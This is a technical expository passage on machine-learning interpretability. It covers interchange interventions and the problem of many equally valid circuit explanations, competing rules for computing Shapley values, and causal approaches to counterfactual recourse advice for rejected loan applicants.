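1. Run the network on (4, 5, 6) and record the values at that location. If the hypothesis is right, they represent 9.
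2. Run the network on (1, 2, 3), for which it normally returns 6, but replace the values at that location with the recorded ones.
3. Compare the output with the algorithm's prediction, which is 9 + 3 = 12.

This swap is called an interchange intervention. The inserted values come from a real run, so they are always values that the location can produce.

An output of 12 would not show which two inputs' sum is stored. Each number in (4, 5, 6) is 3 higher than its counterpart in (1, 2, 3), so storing the sum of any two inputs leads to the same prediction. Recording the values from a run on (4, 6, 9) instead would distinguish the three possibilities.

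| What the location stores | Output for (1, 2, 3) with values from (4, 5, 6) | Output for (1, 2, 3) with values from (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the first two numbers | 12 | 13 |
| Sum of the last two numbers | 12 | 16 |
| Sum of the first and third | 12 | 15 |
| Sum of all three | 15 | 19 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 | 6 |

Researchers therefore test many pairs of inputs. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the proportion of pairs for which the network's output after the swap matches the algorithm's. On a yes-or-no task, guessing would score about 50%. Even a high score is useful only if the algorithm is simpler than the network, since, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out, any circuit is a perfect interpretation of itself.

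Even 100% accuracy would not show when the addition happens, because the location might hold the first two numbers separately, with a later layer adding them. Swapping the location's entire contents would give the same outputs whether it held the two numbers or their sum. A researcher could distinguish these cases by swapping only the part that seems to hold the first number. If the numbers are separate, inserting the 4 from (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 2, 3) gives 4 + 2 + 3 = 9.

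### From toy addition to language

Geiger and colleagues applied the method to networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. One pair was "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread", which contradict each other. After training, BERT, a language model from 2018, classified 88% of the hardest test pairs correctly, compared with 46% for an older type of network. The researchers suspected that BERT compared matching phrases, such as "baker" and "angry baker", and then combined the results.

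They took 1,000 examples, swapped internal values between every pair, and looked for the largest set of examples within which every swap gave the predicted answer. For almost every phrase comparison in the algorithm, they found a sizeable set for BERT and a much smaller one for the older network. They chose the locations and sets that best matched the algorithm, so selection could account for some of the agreement, but the older network did much worse under the same selection. The algorithm therefore seems to describe BERT's behaviour, though only on some of the examples.

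They also compared this test with probes, which are small models trained to read a property from a network's internal values. Probes could detect the relation between two phrases at almost every location tested, but swaps showed that the network used this information at only a few of them.

A probe can even succeed on a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent brain activity related to the people's emotions. The 2025 paper compares probes on BERT with probes on 100 copies that have random weights. In classifying film reviews as positive or negative, probes on every layer of the real BERT beat guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the random copies. In identifying parts of speech,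 only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random copies. A network with random weights passes along enough information about each word for a probe to learn some grammar, even though the network itself has learned none.

A variable may also be spread across many neurons that each have several functions. Distributed alignment search, a method used in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, therefore looks for a few directions, or weighted combinations of neurons, in the space of internal values. It leaves the network unchanged and adjusts the directions until swapping values along them gives the outputs that the algorithm predicts. *Arithmetic in the Wild* concludes that the language model Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts such as the days of the week.

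### Claims that go beyond the experiments

Researchers often describe such results in stronger terms than the experiments justify. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, examined 186 claims about the internal parts of models from 50 papers. They classified each claim's wording and method by Pearl's three levels: association, intervention and counterfactuals. For 53.5% of the claims, the wording was at a higher level than the method. Typically, an experiment had shown that changing a component changed the output, and the paper then called that component "the circuit" for the behaviour. The experiment shows that changing the component is one way to change the output, but not that it is the only way, or that the behaviour depends on the component.

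The exact percentage deserves little weight. It falls to 47% without the claims that counted only because of conventional wording, such as "the" in "the circuit". Language models did most of the labelling, and the seven that classified every claim agreed only moderately about the size of the gap (0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The study counted words such as "encodes" as counterfactual claims, though many researchers use "encodes" to mean only that a probe can read the information. Joshi and colleagues say their result does not show that the underlying findings are unreliable.

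They also say that claims about whether a component was necessary for a particular output are counterfactual, and largely unverifiable without further controls. That is true of patients but less so of networks, because a researcher can disable a component by replacing its value with a chosen one, then rerun the same input. It is much harder to show that no other explanation would fit the results equally well.

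### Many explanations, all with perfect scores

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measured how many explanations can pass the same test. They trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could check a very large share of the possible explanations.

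The XOR of two inputs, a and b, can be computed in several ways. One method checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and returns 1 if only the first check succeeds. Another checks whether a is 1 and b is 0, and whether b is 1 and a is 0, and returns 1 if either check succeeds. These methods always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps, so an explanation of a network that computes XOR should identify which steps the network takes.

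The researchers first looked for circuits, which are parts of the network that still give the right answers when everything else is removed. They found 85 that made no errors. They could interpret the neurons of each circuit as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They then started from two algorithms and looked for neurons that matched the intermediate steps under interchange interventions. They found 159 mappings with 100% accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

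As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit method and from 8 to 3,700 for the interchange method. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid mapping, and none had exactly one interpretation as a circuit. Training a network on several logic tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because it left fewer spare neurons.

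XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from a little added noise, so there are few ways to tell rival explanations apart. A language model receives far more varied inputs, which might rule out more of them. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to such models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why. They also trained a larger network on handwritten zeros and ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers, although those layers were tiny.

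Some of the explanations they count as incompatible may also be true together, because a network can contain backups. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. Neurons A and B both copy the input X, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Disabling either neuron leaves every output correct, so each one alone passes as the explanation. This is like the case of the two arsonists, where either match is enough to burn the forest. Preferring the simplest explanation does not help, since the two are equally simple.

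An interchange intervention helps here. If researchers give the network the input 0 but set A to 1, its value when the input is 1, the output becomes 1. An explanation that involves only B predicts 0, so this test rules it out. The same test with B rules out the explanation that involves only A, which leaves the explanation that includes both neurons. But all 159 mappings for the XOR network had passed interchange tests, so these interventions do not always single out one explanation. In a large network, researchers do not know in advance which interventions would expose the backups. The paper recommends reporting every explanation that survives testing instead of picking one.

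Méloux and colleagues note that how much this matters depends on the purpose. Any explanation that reliably predicts or controls a network's behaviour is enough for those purposes, but identifying the steps the network actually takes requires evidence that rules out the other explanations.

### When the mapping does the work

A test can also become too easy if researchers can describe a network's internal values however they like. Suppose a location in the addition network holds the three inputs, 1, 2 and 3. A researcher can describe these values as (3, 2, 3), meaning the sum of the first two numbers, the second number and the third. Replacing the sum with 9 gives (9, 2, 3). Converted back to the network's values, this is (7, 2, 3), because the first number must be 9 − 2 = 7. The network adds these up and returns 12, which matches the algorithm's output of 9 + 3. The network passes the test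 even if it never adds just the first two numbers, because the researcher's description supplies that sum.

In this example the sum has no location of its own, since changing it meant changing the value that held the first input. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that agreement between an algorithm and a network under interventions does not necessarily show where in the network each variable is.

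Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly with any network that solves it, if there are no limits on the mapping between them. The proof makes four further assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as sentences are. Every layer must preserve all the information about the input, and it must be possible to set each layer so that the network produces any possible output. The network must also have enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps. Sutter and colleagues argue that many real networks roughly meet these conditions.

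They then trained neural networks as flexible mappings and tested these mappings on language models. In one input, two friends called Juana and Kristi find a mango, and the text ends with "Kristi gave it to". The correct next word is "Juana". The algorithm's only intermediate variable recorded the order of the names. The language models had between 31 million and 410 million parameters, and the two smallest never learned the task. Yet the mappings reached 100% interchange accuracy even on untrained models with random weights.

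With the largest model, the most flexible mapping scored almost perfectly at every stage of training, although the model only began to solve the task after about 3,000 steps. Mappings restricted to weighted combinations of neurons, as in distributed alignment search, scored almost perfectly only once training was complete. Restricting the mapping makes the test informative again, but a network that stores a variable in a more complicated form may then fail it. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how flexible a mapping should be.

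The mappings did not always work in practice. In an experiment with a smaller network, accuracy stayed at around 50% with every type of mapping for one algorithm, which began by copying the first input. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their mapping network was too small. The theorem guarantees that a perfect mapping exists, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can find it from a limited number of examples.

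Philosophers of mind have faced a similar problem. Geiger, Harding and Icard recall early theories that a physical system carries out a computation if its states can be matched with the computation's states. Critics replied that such matches are too easy to find. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that looser limits on mappings may allow too many claims about what a network represents, and argue that the best way to approach the issue is through generalization and prediction. Sutter and colleagues likewise describe the perfect mapping in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting, which may fail on new inputs.

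This answers the theorem better than it answers the experiments, because Sutter and colleagues measured accuracy on examples that they had not used to train the mappings. But those examples had the same structure as the training examples, so sentences of a different form would be a harder test. More careful sampling would not solve the problem by itself. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) tests an explanation by swapping random combinations of its variables, but it takes both the explanation and the mapping as given. Running the same search on a copy of the network with random weights is a simpler safeguard. It would have exposed the problem with the mappings in the name experiment, since they scored 100% on the random network too.

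## Shapley values and the choice between model inputs and real-world features

People often use Shapley values to measure how much each input contributed to a network's output, without examining the network's internal parts. Lloyd Shapley introduced these values in 1953 as a way to divide a team's earnings among its members. They became one of the most popular kinds of attribution after 2017, when Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee presented SHAP, a method and software package for computing them. The calculation treats some features as unknown, and researchers disagree about what "unknown" should mean. The disagreement is largely about whether an explanation should account for how the features affect one another in the real world.

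### Dividing up an output

The calculation starts from the model's average output, with every feature unknown. It then reveals the features one at a time and records how much the mean output changes at each step. The changes depend on the order, so each feature's credit is its average change over all possible orders:

φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(features before i, plus i) − v(features before i)].

Here n is the number of features, the sum runs over all n! orderings of the features, and the value function v is the mean output when only the listed features are known.

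In the earlier example f(a, b) = ab, each input was spread evenly from 0 to 10, so the average output was 25. For the input (3, 9), revealing a and then b changes the mean output from 25 to 15 to 27. Revealing b first changes it from 25 to 45 to 27. So a contributes −10 or −18, an average of −14, and b contributes 20 or 12, an average of 16. These credits add up to 2, the difference between the output and its average. The average causal effects for the same input were −10 and 20, which left −8 from the interaction, and Shapley values split that −8 equally between a and b.

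Shapley proved that no other division has all four of these properties: the credits add up to the total, players who always contribute equally get equal credit, a player who never changes the value function's output gets nothing, and the credits from two games add up when the games are combined. These guarantees hold for any value function, but users still have to choose one. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so the software has to fill in the missing features and average the model's output over their possible values.

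### Three ways to treat a feature as unknown

Suppose a model predicts bicycle rentals from the season and the temperature. The three main rules fill in the missing feature differently.

| Rule | Value function v(S) | Temperature, if only "winter" is known | Season, if only "30 °C" is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Mean of f with S fixed and the other inputs drawn from all the data | That of any day | Any season |
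| Conditional | Mean of f among cases with these values of S | That of a winter day | Mostly summer |
| Causal | Mean of f under do(S), using a causal graph of the features | That of a winter day | Any season |

The causal rule treats the two columns differently because the season affects the temperature, but heating the air would not change the season. All three rules give the same result if the features are unrelated.

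The names are confusing. Many researchers call the marginal rule "interventional" because it amounts to intervening on the model's inputs. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses "causal" for the rule that intervenes on the real-world features.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional rule. This rule is hard to compute because it requires the distribution of the unknown features for every possible set of known ones, so their software assumed that the features were independent and used the marginal rule as an approximation. Other researchers then tried to approximate the conditional rule more closely. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue that the marginal rule was the right one and that trying to improve on it was a mistake.

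### Credit for a feature the model ignores

Their example is the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which ignores x₂. In the data, x₁ and x₂ are always equal, and both are 0 or 1 with equal probability. For an input where both are 1, the value functions are as follows.

| Known features | Conditional rule | Marginal rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Under the conditional rule, x₂ contributes 1/2 if revealed first, because anyone who knows x₂ also knows x₁, and nothing if revealed second. Its credit is the average, 1/4, as is x₁'s. Under the marginal rule, x₂ gets 0 and x₁ gets 1/2. The conditional result is consistent with Shapley's guarantee that useless players get no credit, because revealing x₂ does change the value function. But someone who reads the conditional credits as an account of which inputs the program used will wrongly conclude that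 it used x₂.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same effect in health records from 25,535 people. Their model predicted death within five years without using body mass index, but the conditional rule still gave body mass index some credit. They suggest that this could help uncover bias, for example when a model relies on stand-ins for a sensitive feature that its developers deliberately left out. But the credit alone cannot confirm that a model is using an input as a stand-in. The inputs here included waist circumference, which is correlated with body mass index but might help predict death in its own right.

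Heskes and colleagues use a similar model to argue that the marginal rule is incomplete. The model is f = βx₂, both features have mean zero, and the mean of x₂ given x₁ is αx₁. Suppose α = 0.5, β = 2 and x₁ = x₂ = 1. The output is 2 and the average output is 0, so the credits must add up to 2. The output is 2 whenever x₂ is known, so the rules can differ only in the mean output they use when x₁ alone is known.

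Under the marginal rule, revealing x₁ doesn't change the mean output, so the credits for x₁ and x₂ are (0, 2). Under the conditional rule, x₂ averages 0.5 when x₁ = 1, so revealing x₁ first raises the mean output to 1. Revealing it second adds nothing, so the credits are (0.5, 1.5). The causal rule also gives (0.5, 1.5) if x₁ causes x₂. If a hidden common cause links the two instead, setting x₁ doesn't change x₂, and the credits are (0, 2).

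Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, keep the conditional rule but average only over orders in which known causes come before their effects. If x₁ causes x₂, then x₁ always comes first and gets the full 1, which leaves 1 for x₂. Their method no longer guarantees equal credit for equal contributions.

| Method | x₁ causes x₂ | x₂ causes x₁ | Hidden common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
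| Marginal | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Conditional | (0.5, 1.5) | (0.5, 1.5) | (0.5, 1.5) |
| Causal | (0.5, 1.5) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Asymmetric, conditional | (1, 1) | (0, 2) | (0.5, 1.5) |
| Asymmetric, causal | (1, 1) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |

When the two features share a hidden common cause, neither has to come first in the ordering, so Frye and colleagues' method gives x₁ half a point that no intervention on x₁ would produce. Combining their ordering with the causal rule, as in the last row, removes that half point.

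### Direct and indirect effects

Heskes and colleagues also split each contribution into a direct effect and an indirect effect through the features not yet revealed. In their example, all the credit for x₂ is direct and any credit for x₁ is indirect.

The marginal rule never lets the other features respond, so it captures only direct effects, like the 2019 method of Chattopadhyay and colleagues.

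Heskes and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that predicts daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., from the long-term trend, the season and the weather. On October 10 and December 3, 2012, the temperature was about 13 °C, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. The marginal credits were nearly the same for both days and went mainly to temperature. The asymmetric credits went mainly to the season, and the causal credits were in between.

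They prefer the causal credits because 13 °C is cool for October and warm for December. They appeal to a psychological theory that people explain an event by comparing it with what would have been normal. Under the marginal rule, the normal temperature is the average for the whole year.

The researchers based the causal graph on their own judgement. They assumed that seasons affect the weather, which few would dispute, and that the weather variables all influence one another, which is more doubtful. One of those variables was how warm the air feels, and calmer wind makes a day feel warmer without changing the thermometer reading. The illustration shows that the rules give different credits, but there are no correct credits to compare them with. Heskes and colleagues leave it to future user studies to test whether their explanations meet people's needs.

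### The program's inputs or the real features

Janzing and colleagues base their argument on the distinction between a real-world feature and the number entered into the program. Changing the entry for the season does not change the entry for the temperature, even though the season affects the temperature outdoors. The only causal knowledge needed is that the inputs cause the output, and intervening on the inputs then gives exactly the marginal rule. When a single feature is known, the value function is the average shown in a partial dependence plot.

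Heskes and colleagues want to explain a prediction in the setting where it arises, so they choose not to distinguish model inputs from real-world features. For example, when summer comes, the temperature rises, and the model receives both the season and the temperature as inputs.

The two sides mostly answer different questions. The marginal rule describes how the model's prediction changes when a clerk enters the wrong season. A rental company that wants to know how the arrival of summer will change the predictions needs the causal rule and a defensible causal graph.

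Neither rule explains the rentals themselves. Heskes and colleagues' method measures how features affect the model's prediction of the target, although they write at one point that each contribution estimates a feature's total effect on the target itself. The method's causal graph covers only the relations among the model's features.

### Experiments on each side

Janzing and colleagues tested the rules on linear models, using simulated data and smartphone motion recordings. They defined a feature's correct credit as its weight times the difference between its value and its average. The marginal rule came closer to this standard. But for a linear model, its credits equal that formula apart from estimation error, so the experiment could not show which rule explains a model better.

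Chen and colleagues compared the marginal and conditional rules on two practical tasks. For the first, they trained a model to predict which borrowers would default on loans. They ranked each applicant's features by credit under each rule, then replaced up to ten of them with their average values, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This result was also almost certain, because in such a model a feature's marginal credit is the amount by which the log-odds of default fall when the feature is set to its average. Still, the test measures what an explanation of the model should get right, and the conditional rule did worse because it gave credit to features that the model hardly used.

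For the second task, they used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then trained a lasso, a linear model that tends to use only a few features from each correlated group. The conditional rule ranked more of the 40 genes near the top, because it also gave credit to unused genes that were correlated with the ones the model used.

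Chen and colleagues conclude that the marginal rule is "true to the model" and the conditional rule "true to the data". But the conditional rule reflects correlations in the data, so it cannot distinguish a causal gene from one that merely varies with it. In the simulation, no gene was an effect of the drug response, so no effect could rank highly as if it were a cause, the way fever could in a search for the causes of disease. Chen and colleagues also got similar results by applying the marginal rule to an elastic net, a linear model that spreads weight over correlated features. Training it took seconds, whereas the preparatory calculations for the conditional rule took six hours.

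### Revealing causes first

Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census records to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. To compute asymmetric Shapley values, they revealed age, sex, race and native country before features such as education, occupation and marital status. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, accounting for about 3 percentage points of the model's accuracy. Sex alone gave the network some ability to predict income because it is related to marital status, occupation and working hours. Reading this as an effect of sex requires assuming that no hidden factor influences both sex and the later features, an assumption that is much less plausible for native country.

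They also reversed the order to test for discrimination in simulated college admissions. In one dataset, the college admitted 62% of men and 38% of women, but only because more women applied to the more competitive department. In the other, men also benefited from unrecorded referrals, and the college admitted 64% of men and 36% of women. When department came before gender, the credit for gender was about zero in the fair dataset and clearly positive in the unfair one. Ordinary Shapley values could not distinguish the two cases, because they generally give gender some credit in both.

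The test can give a false alarm if an unrecorded factor, such as talent, affects both the choice of department and admission. Among applicants to the same department, gender and talent may then be correlated, just as flu and sunstroke are among people with a fever. A model would learn to use gender even if the college had ignored it.

In the experiment they checked most thoroughly, Frye and colleagues used one-second recordings of brain activity, each with 178 time steps, to detect epileptic seizures. When the steps were revealed in order, the credits fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps. They then trained separate models on progressively longer opening segments of the recordings, and the models' accuracy closely matched the running total of the credits. This confirms that asymmetric credits measure how much accuracy each step adds beyond the earlier ones, but it does not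 test whether they measure causal effects.

Heskes and colleagues object that asymmetric credits can change suddenly for no good reason. Suppose a model computes the XOR of two independent fair coins, x₁ and x₂, and returns 1. The average output is 1/2, so each coin gets a credit of 1/4. If someone adds a zero-strength causal arrow from x₁ to x₂, the asymmetric method must consider x₁ first. Knowing x₁ alone doesn't change the expected output, so its credit falls to 0 and the credit for x₂ rises to 1/2. The causal credits stay at 1/4 each. They accept that asymmetric credits may be preferable when events have a clear order in time, because people then tend to blame the root cause.

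### Impossible inputs and duplicate features

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) calls the choice between the marginal and conditional rules a catch-22. The marginal rule runs the model on combinations of feature values that cannot occur. If a developer defines a third feature as the product of the first two, the rule will almost always break that relationship. In the census data, it can produce a person listed as both a husband and never married. As with the impossible irises, the model's outputs for such cases affect the explanations of ordinary ones. Kumar and colleagues cite work showing that a developer can exploit this by building a model that discriminates against real people but behaves well on unrealistic inputs, so that its explanations look fair.

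The conditional rule avoids most impossible inputs, but it gives credit to unused features, and its results depend on which features the analyst includes. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features, A and B, which both average zero and both equal 1 in this case. Each gets 1/2 of the credit. If the analyst adds C, an exact copy of B, A's credit rises to 2/3, while B and C get 1/6 each. The model's outputs are the same, but an auditor who includes C could reach a different conclusion about A's influence than one who leaves it out.

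In *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, Rozenfeld (2024) replies that the two problems are not equally serious. With two features, the conditional credits are the average of the asymmetric credits for two opposite causal graphs. In the earlier example, the asymmetric credits are (1, 1) if x₁ causes x₂ and (0, 2) if x₂ causes x₁, and their average is (0.5, 1.5). Rozenfeld concludes that the conditional rule treats correlation as causation and that nobody should use it with correlated features. The marginal rule has only practical problems, caused by sparse data and models that extrapolate badly.

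The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion follows only if people read the credits causally. The conditional rule also measures how much learning a feature's value changes the expected output, which is reasonable to want to know. The marginal rule's problems are more than practical if a developer is deliberately hiding discrimination. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) tries to unify the two rules by breaking the Shapley value into parts.

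Kumar and colleagues also discuss Frye and colleagues' proposal, which gives no credit to a copy known to be an effect of the original. They consider it a significant limitation that the results depend so much on what the analyst already knows about causes. Rozenfeld answers that leaving out causal knowledge only replaces explicit assumptions with hidden ones. This seems right, though an explicit assumption can still be wrong, and Frye and colleagues warn that an incorrect causal order would cancel their method's benefits.

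Some of Kumar and colleagues' objections apply whichever rule is used. If a model multiplies two independent features that average zero, they get equal credit, so values of 1 and 10 get 5 each. Users also cannot tell from the credits which change to an input would improve the outcome. In one study they cite, many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's results but still used them to decide whether a model was ready for use. Another found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether predictions were correct.

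### Practice in 2026

*shapr* (2025) describes a package for R and Python that computes causal and asymmetric Shapley values. Users have to supply at least a partial causal order of the features. For causal Shapley values, they also have to state whether features at the same level of that order are related through a hidden common cause or through mutual influence.

*Causal SHAP* (2025) instead obtains the graph from a causal discovery algorithm, which makes the graph uncertain. It also scales each feature's credit by its estimated causal effect on the target, so a feature with no causal path to the target gets zero. In a model that predicts disease, fever would get no credit because it is a symptom, however heavily the model relied on it, so the credits no longer faithfully explain the model. Researchers continue to propose other graph-based versions, such as the one in *Feature Attribution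 in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026), which intervenes on the graph's arrows.

*Null importance* (2026) points out that the meaning of a zero credit depends entirely on the value function. In the example with α and β, a zero for x₁ under the marginal rule means only that the model does not use x₁ directly, while under the causal rule it also means that x₁ has no effect through x₂.

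Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that a Shapley value is not fully specified unless its value function is named. They propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions, which includes the value function and the data from which the software draws replacement values. In their sample report for a credit-risk model, they name the marginal rule and 1,000 reference cases, and warn that income and debt-to-income ratio are correlated. For tabular data, they recommend using the marginal rule by default and discussing the conditional rule where features are closely tied, for example because one is calculated from another.

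The checklist is a proposal, and Sarpong and Commey say that the debate over the rules "remains live". None of the ten items requires a causal graph of the features, although the causal rule needs one. Terminology is also still a problem. Their survey cites Janzing and colleagues for "causal Shapley", though Janzing and colleagues had argued for leaving relations among the real features out of the calculation. When a study reports causal or interventional Shapley values, readers therefore still have to check which rule it applied.

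## Advice to a rejected loan applicant

Shapley values measure how much each input contributed to a lender's decision, but a rejected applicant usually wants to know what to change. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed telling the applicant the smallest change to the inputs that would have flipped the decision. In their example, a bank turns down an applicant who earns £30,000 but would have approved the loan at an income of £45,000. They wanted such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. Advising applicants on the last of these, known as recourse, also requires knowing how their circumstances affect one another.

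### Finding the smallest change

To find the smallest change, a program keeps the trained model f as it is and searches for inputs x′ that minimize

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

Here x is the actual application, y′ is the desired output, and d measures the distance between the two sets of inputs. The program raises λ until the output is close enough to y′. To calculate d, Wachter and colleagues divide each feature's change by its typical spread in the data and add up the results. This tends to concentrate the change in one or two features, which keeps the explanation short.

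The smallest change depends heavily on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues trained a network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and admission test score. With an unscaled distance, one student would have needed a grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally stops at 4. With a scaled distance, the student needed only a test score of 34.9 instead of 18.3. For both Black students in the examples, the smallest change included being white, which is evidence that the network used race. A smallest change that leaves race the same is not evidence that race made no difference, because it describes only some of the things the output depends on.

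The method uses no causal model of the applicant's life. Wachter and colleagues point out that people can use these explanations to look for errors in their records, and correcting a misrecorded income does not change the recorded savings. They also think an accurate causal model would be extremely difficult to build and explain to the public. Lacking one becomes a problem when applicants try to make the change in real life.

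### When one feature affects another

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, imagine a lender that approves a loan if

salary + 5 × savings ≥ $225,000.

In this example, an applicant's score is their salary plus five times their savings, and a loan requires a score of at least $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 scores $200,000. If savings stay fixed, the salary has to rise to $100,000. But people in this example save 30% of their salary, so each extra dollar of salary also adds 30 cents to savings and raises the score by 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5 dollars. A raise of $10,000 is therefore enough, because it also increases savings to $28,000 and brings the score to $225,000.

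Ignoring the causal link makes the advice too demanding here, and in other cases it can make the advice fail. Suppose a model predicts that a rice paddy would yield more at a higher altitude if nothing else changed. But moving the paddy 100 metres uphill also lowers the temperature by about 1 °C, which may cancel the gain.

Karimi and colleagues therefore search over actions instead of inputs:

minimize cost(A), subject to f(x_A) = approve,

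where A is a feasible set of interventions and x_A is the applicant's counterfactual features, including the side effects of A. If each equation is a function g of the direct causes plus a background term, a feature that the applicant does not act on takes the value

old value + g(new causes) − g(old causes).

For savings, this is 25,000 + 0.3 × 85,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = 28,000. The search can also exclude impossible actions, such as getting younger. It can let a credit score change as a side effect, even though nobody can set it directly.

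The best advice also depends on how one measures the effort a change takes. Karimi and colleagues divide each change by the feature's range. By this measure, saving an extra $5,000 takes about twice as much effort as getting a $10,000 raise, and many applicants would surely disagree.

They also tried the method on German credit records, using gender, age, loan amount and repayment period. For a 32-year-old man who wanted to borrow $1,938, the smallest change was to be six years older. The easiest action was to wait one year and ask for $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period from 24 months to 22. It took 42% less effort. Across 50 rejected applicants, advice based on smallest changes took an average of 39% more effort than the easiest action when the lender's model was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree. The new method was bound to do at least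 as well as the old one, because it minimizes the same measure of effort that the researchers used to compare them. The percentages also assume that the causal equations, which came from linear regressions on the records, are right.

### Unknown equations and unknown graphs

In practice, nobody knows the true equations. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020) proves that if only the causal graph is known, nobody can in general guarantee that an action that affects other features will win approval, however much data they have. As with the xor drug, two systems can agree on the results of every experiment but imply different outcomes for the same person.

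Weaker knowledge is sometimes enough. In the loan example, anyone who knows that a raise never lowers a person's savings can guarantee approval at a salary of $100,000 without knowing the 30% figure. But the claim about savings is also an assumption about individuals, which experiments might refute but generally cannot prove.

Karimi and colleagues replace the guarantee with a probabilistic condition. After the action, the model's expected output must be at least

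0.5 + γ × (standard deviation of the output),

where a larger γ gives a wider safety margin. One version of their method averages over many equations that fit the data, assuming that the background factors add normally distributed noise. Another makes no assumption about the form of the equations. It uses the action's average effect on similar people, meaning those who match the applicant on every feature that the action cannot affect.

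They tested both versions on simulated loan applicants with seven features. These are the results for a lender that used logistic regression, with costs as a percentage of the features' ranges.

| Basis for the advice | Advice that won approval | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| True equations | 100% | 15.8 |
| One fitted set of linear equations | 19% | 15.4 |
| One fitted set of flexible equations | 41% | 15.6 |
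| Average over many equations | 100% | 18.0 |
| Average effect on similar people | 94% | 23.7 |

Advice based on a single set of equations is meant to get the applicant only just past the threshold, so a small error can leave the applicant short. The safety margin prevents most of these failures but requires more effort from applicants. Advice from a single set of equations succeeded least often with this lender. With two other types of model, it succeeded 80% to 94% of the time.

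Karimi and colleagues recommend the individual version if the background factors are stable traits, and the group average if those factors may change before the next application. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) includes such changes in the causal model by giving each person separate background factors, such as stress and sleep, for before and after they act on the advice.

All these methods need the correct causal graph. Suppose salary and savings are correlated only because having wealthy parents tends to increase both. The lender's records could look the same as if higher salaries increased savings, but a raise would not increase the applicant's savings.

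| New salary | Score if a raise increases savings | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| $85,000 | $225,000 | $210,000 |
| $100,000 | $262,500 | $225,000 |

An applicant who follows the causal advice and reaches $85,000 now falls $15,000 short, while the advice that ignored causes works whether or not the causal graph is correct. Causal advice based on a wrong graph can therefore be worse than advice that uses no graph.

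It therefore matters who supplies the graph, and Wachter and colleagues thought it unreasonable to demand one from every lender. In the paper with the loan example, Karimi and colleagues reply that using a smallest change as advice also assumes a graph, one in which no feature affects another, unless applicants can hold the other features still without effort or expense. This is a good reply to anyone who offers smallest changes as advice, but it does not supply the right graph. In *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020) found that the vast majority of methods produced only explanations, which need no graph of the applicant's features.

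If part of the causal graph is known, a lender could recommend only actions whose effects are identifiable, or calculate a range for each effect. The 2020 paper on imperfect causal knowledge suggests both approaches but doesn't test them. The problem is still open in 2026. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* takes the causal model as given and leaves uncertainty about the graph to future work. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (2026) studies that uncertainty.

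### Winning approval without improving

Suppose the applicant borrows $5,000 from relatives and puts it in the bank. This raises the applicant's savings to $30,000 and the lender approves the loan, but the applicant now has an extra debt and is no more likely to repay. König and colleagues call a favourable decision "acceptance" and a favourable real outcome "improvement". The methods described so far search only for changes that lead to acceptance. Even the causal ones model how features affect one another but leave out repayment.

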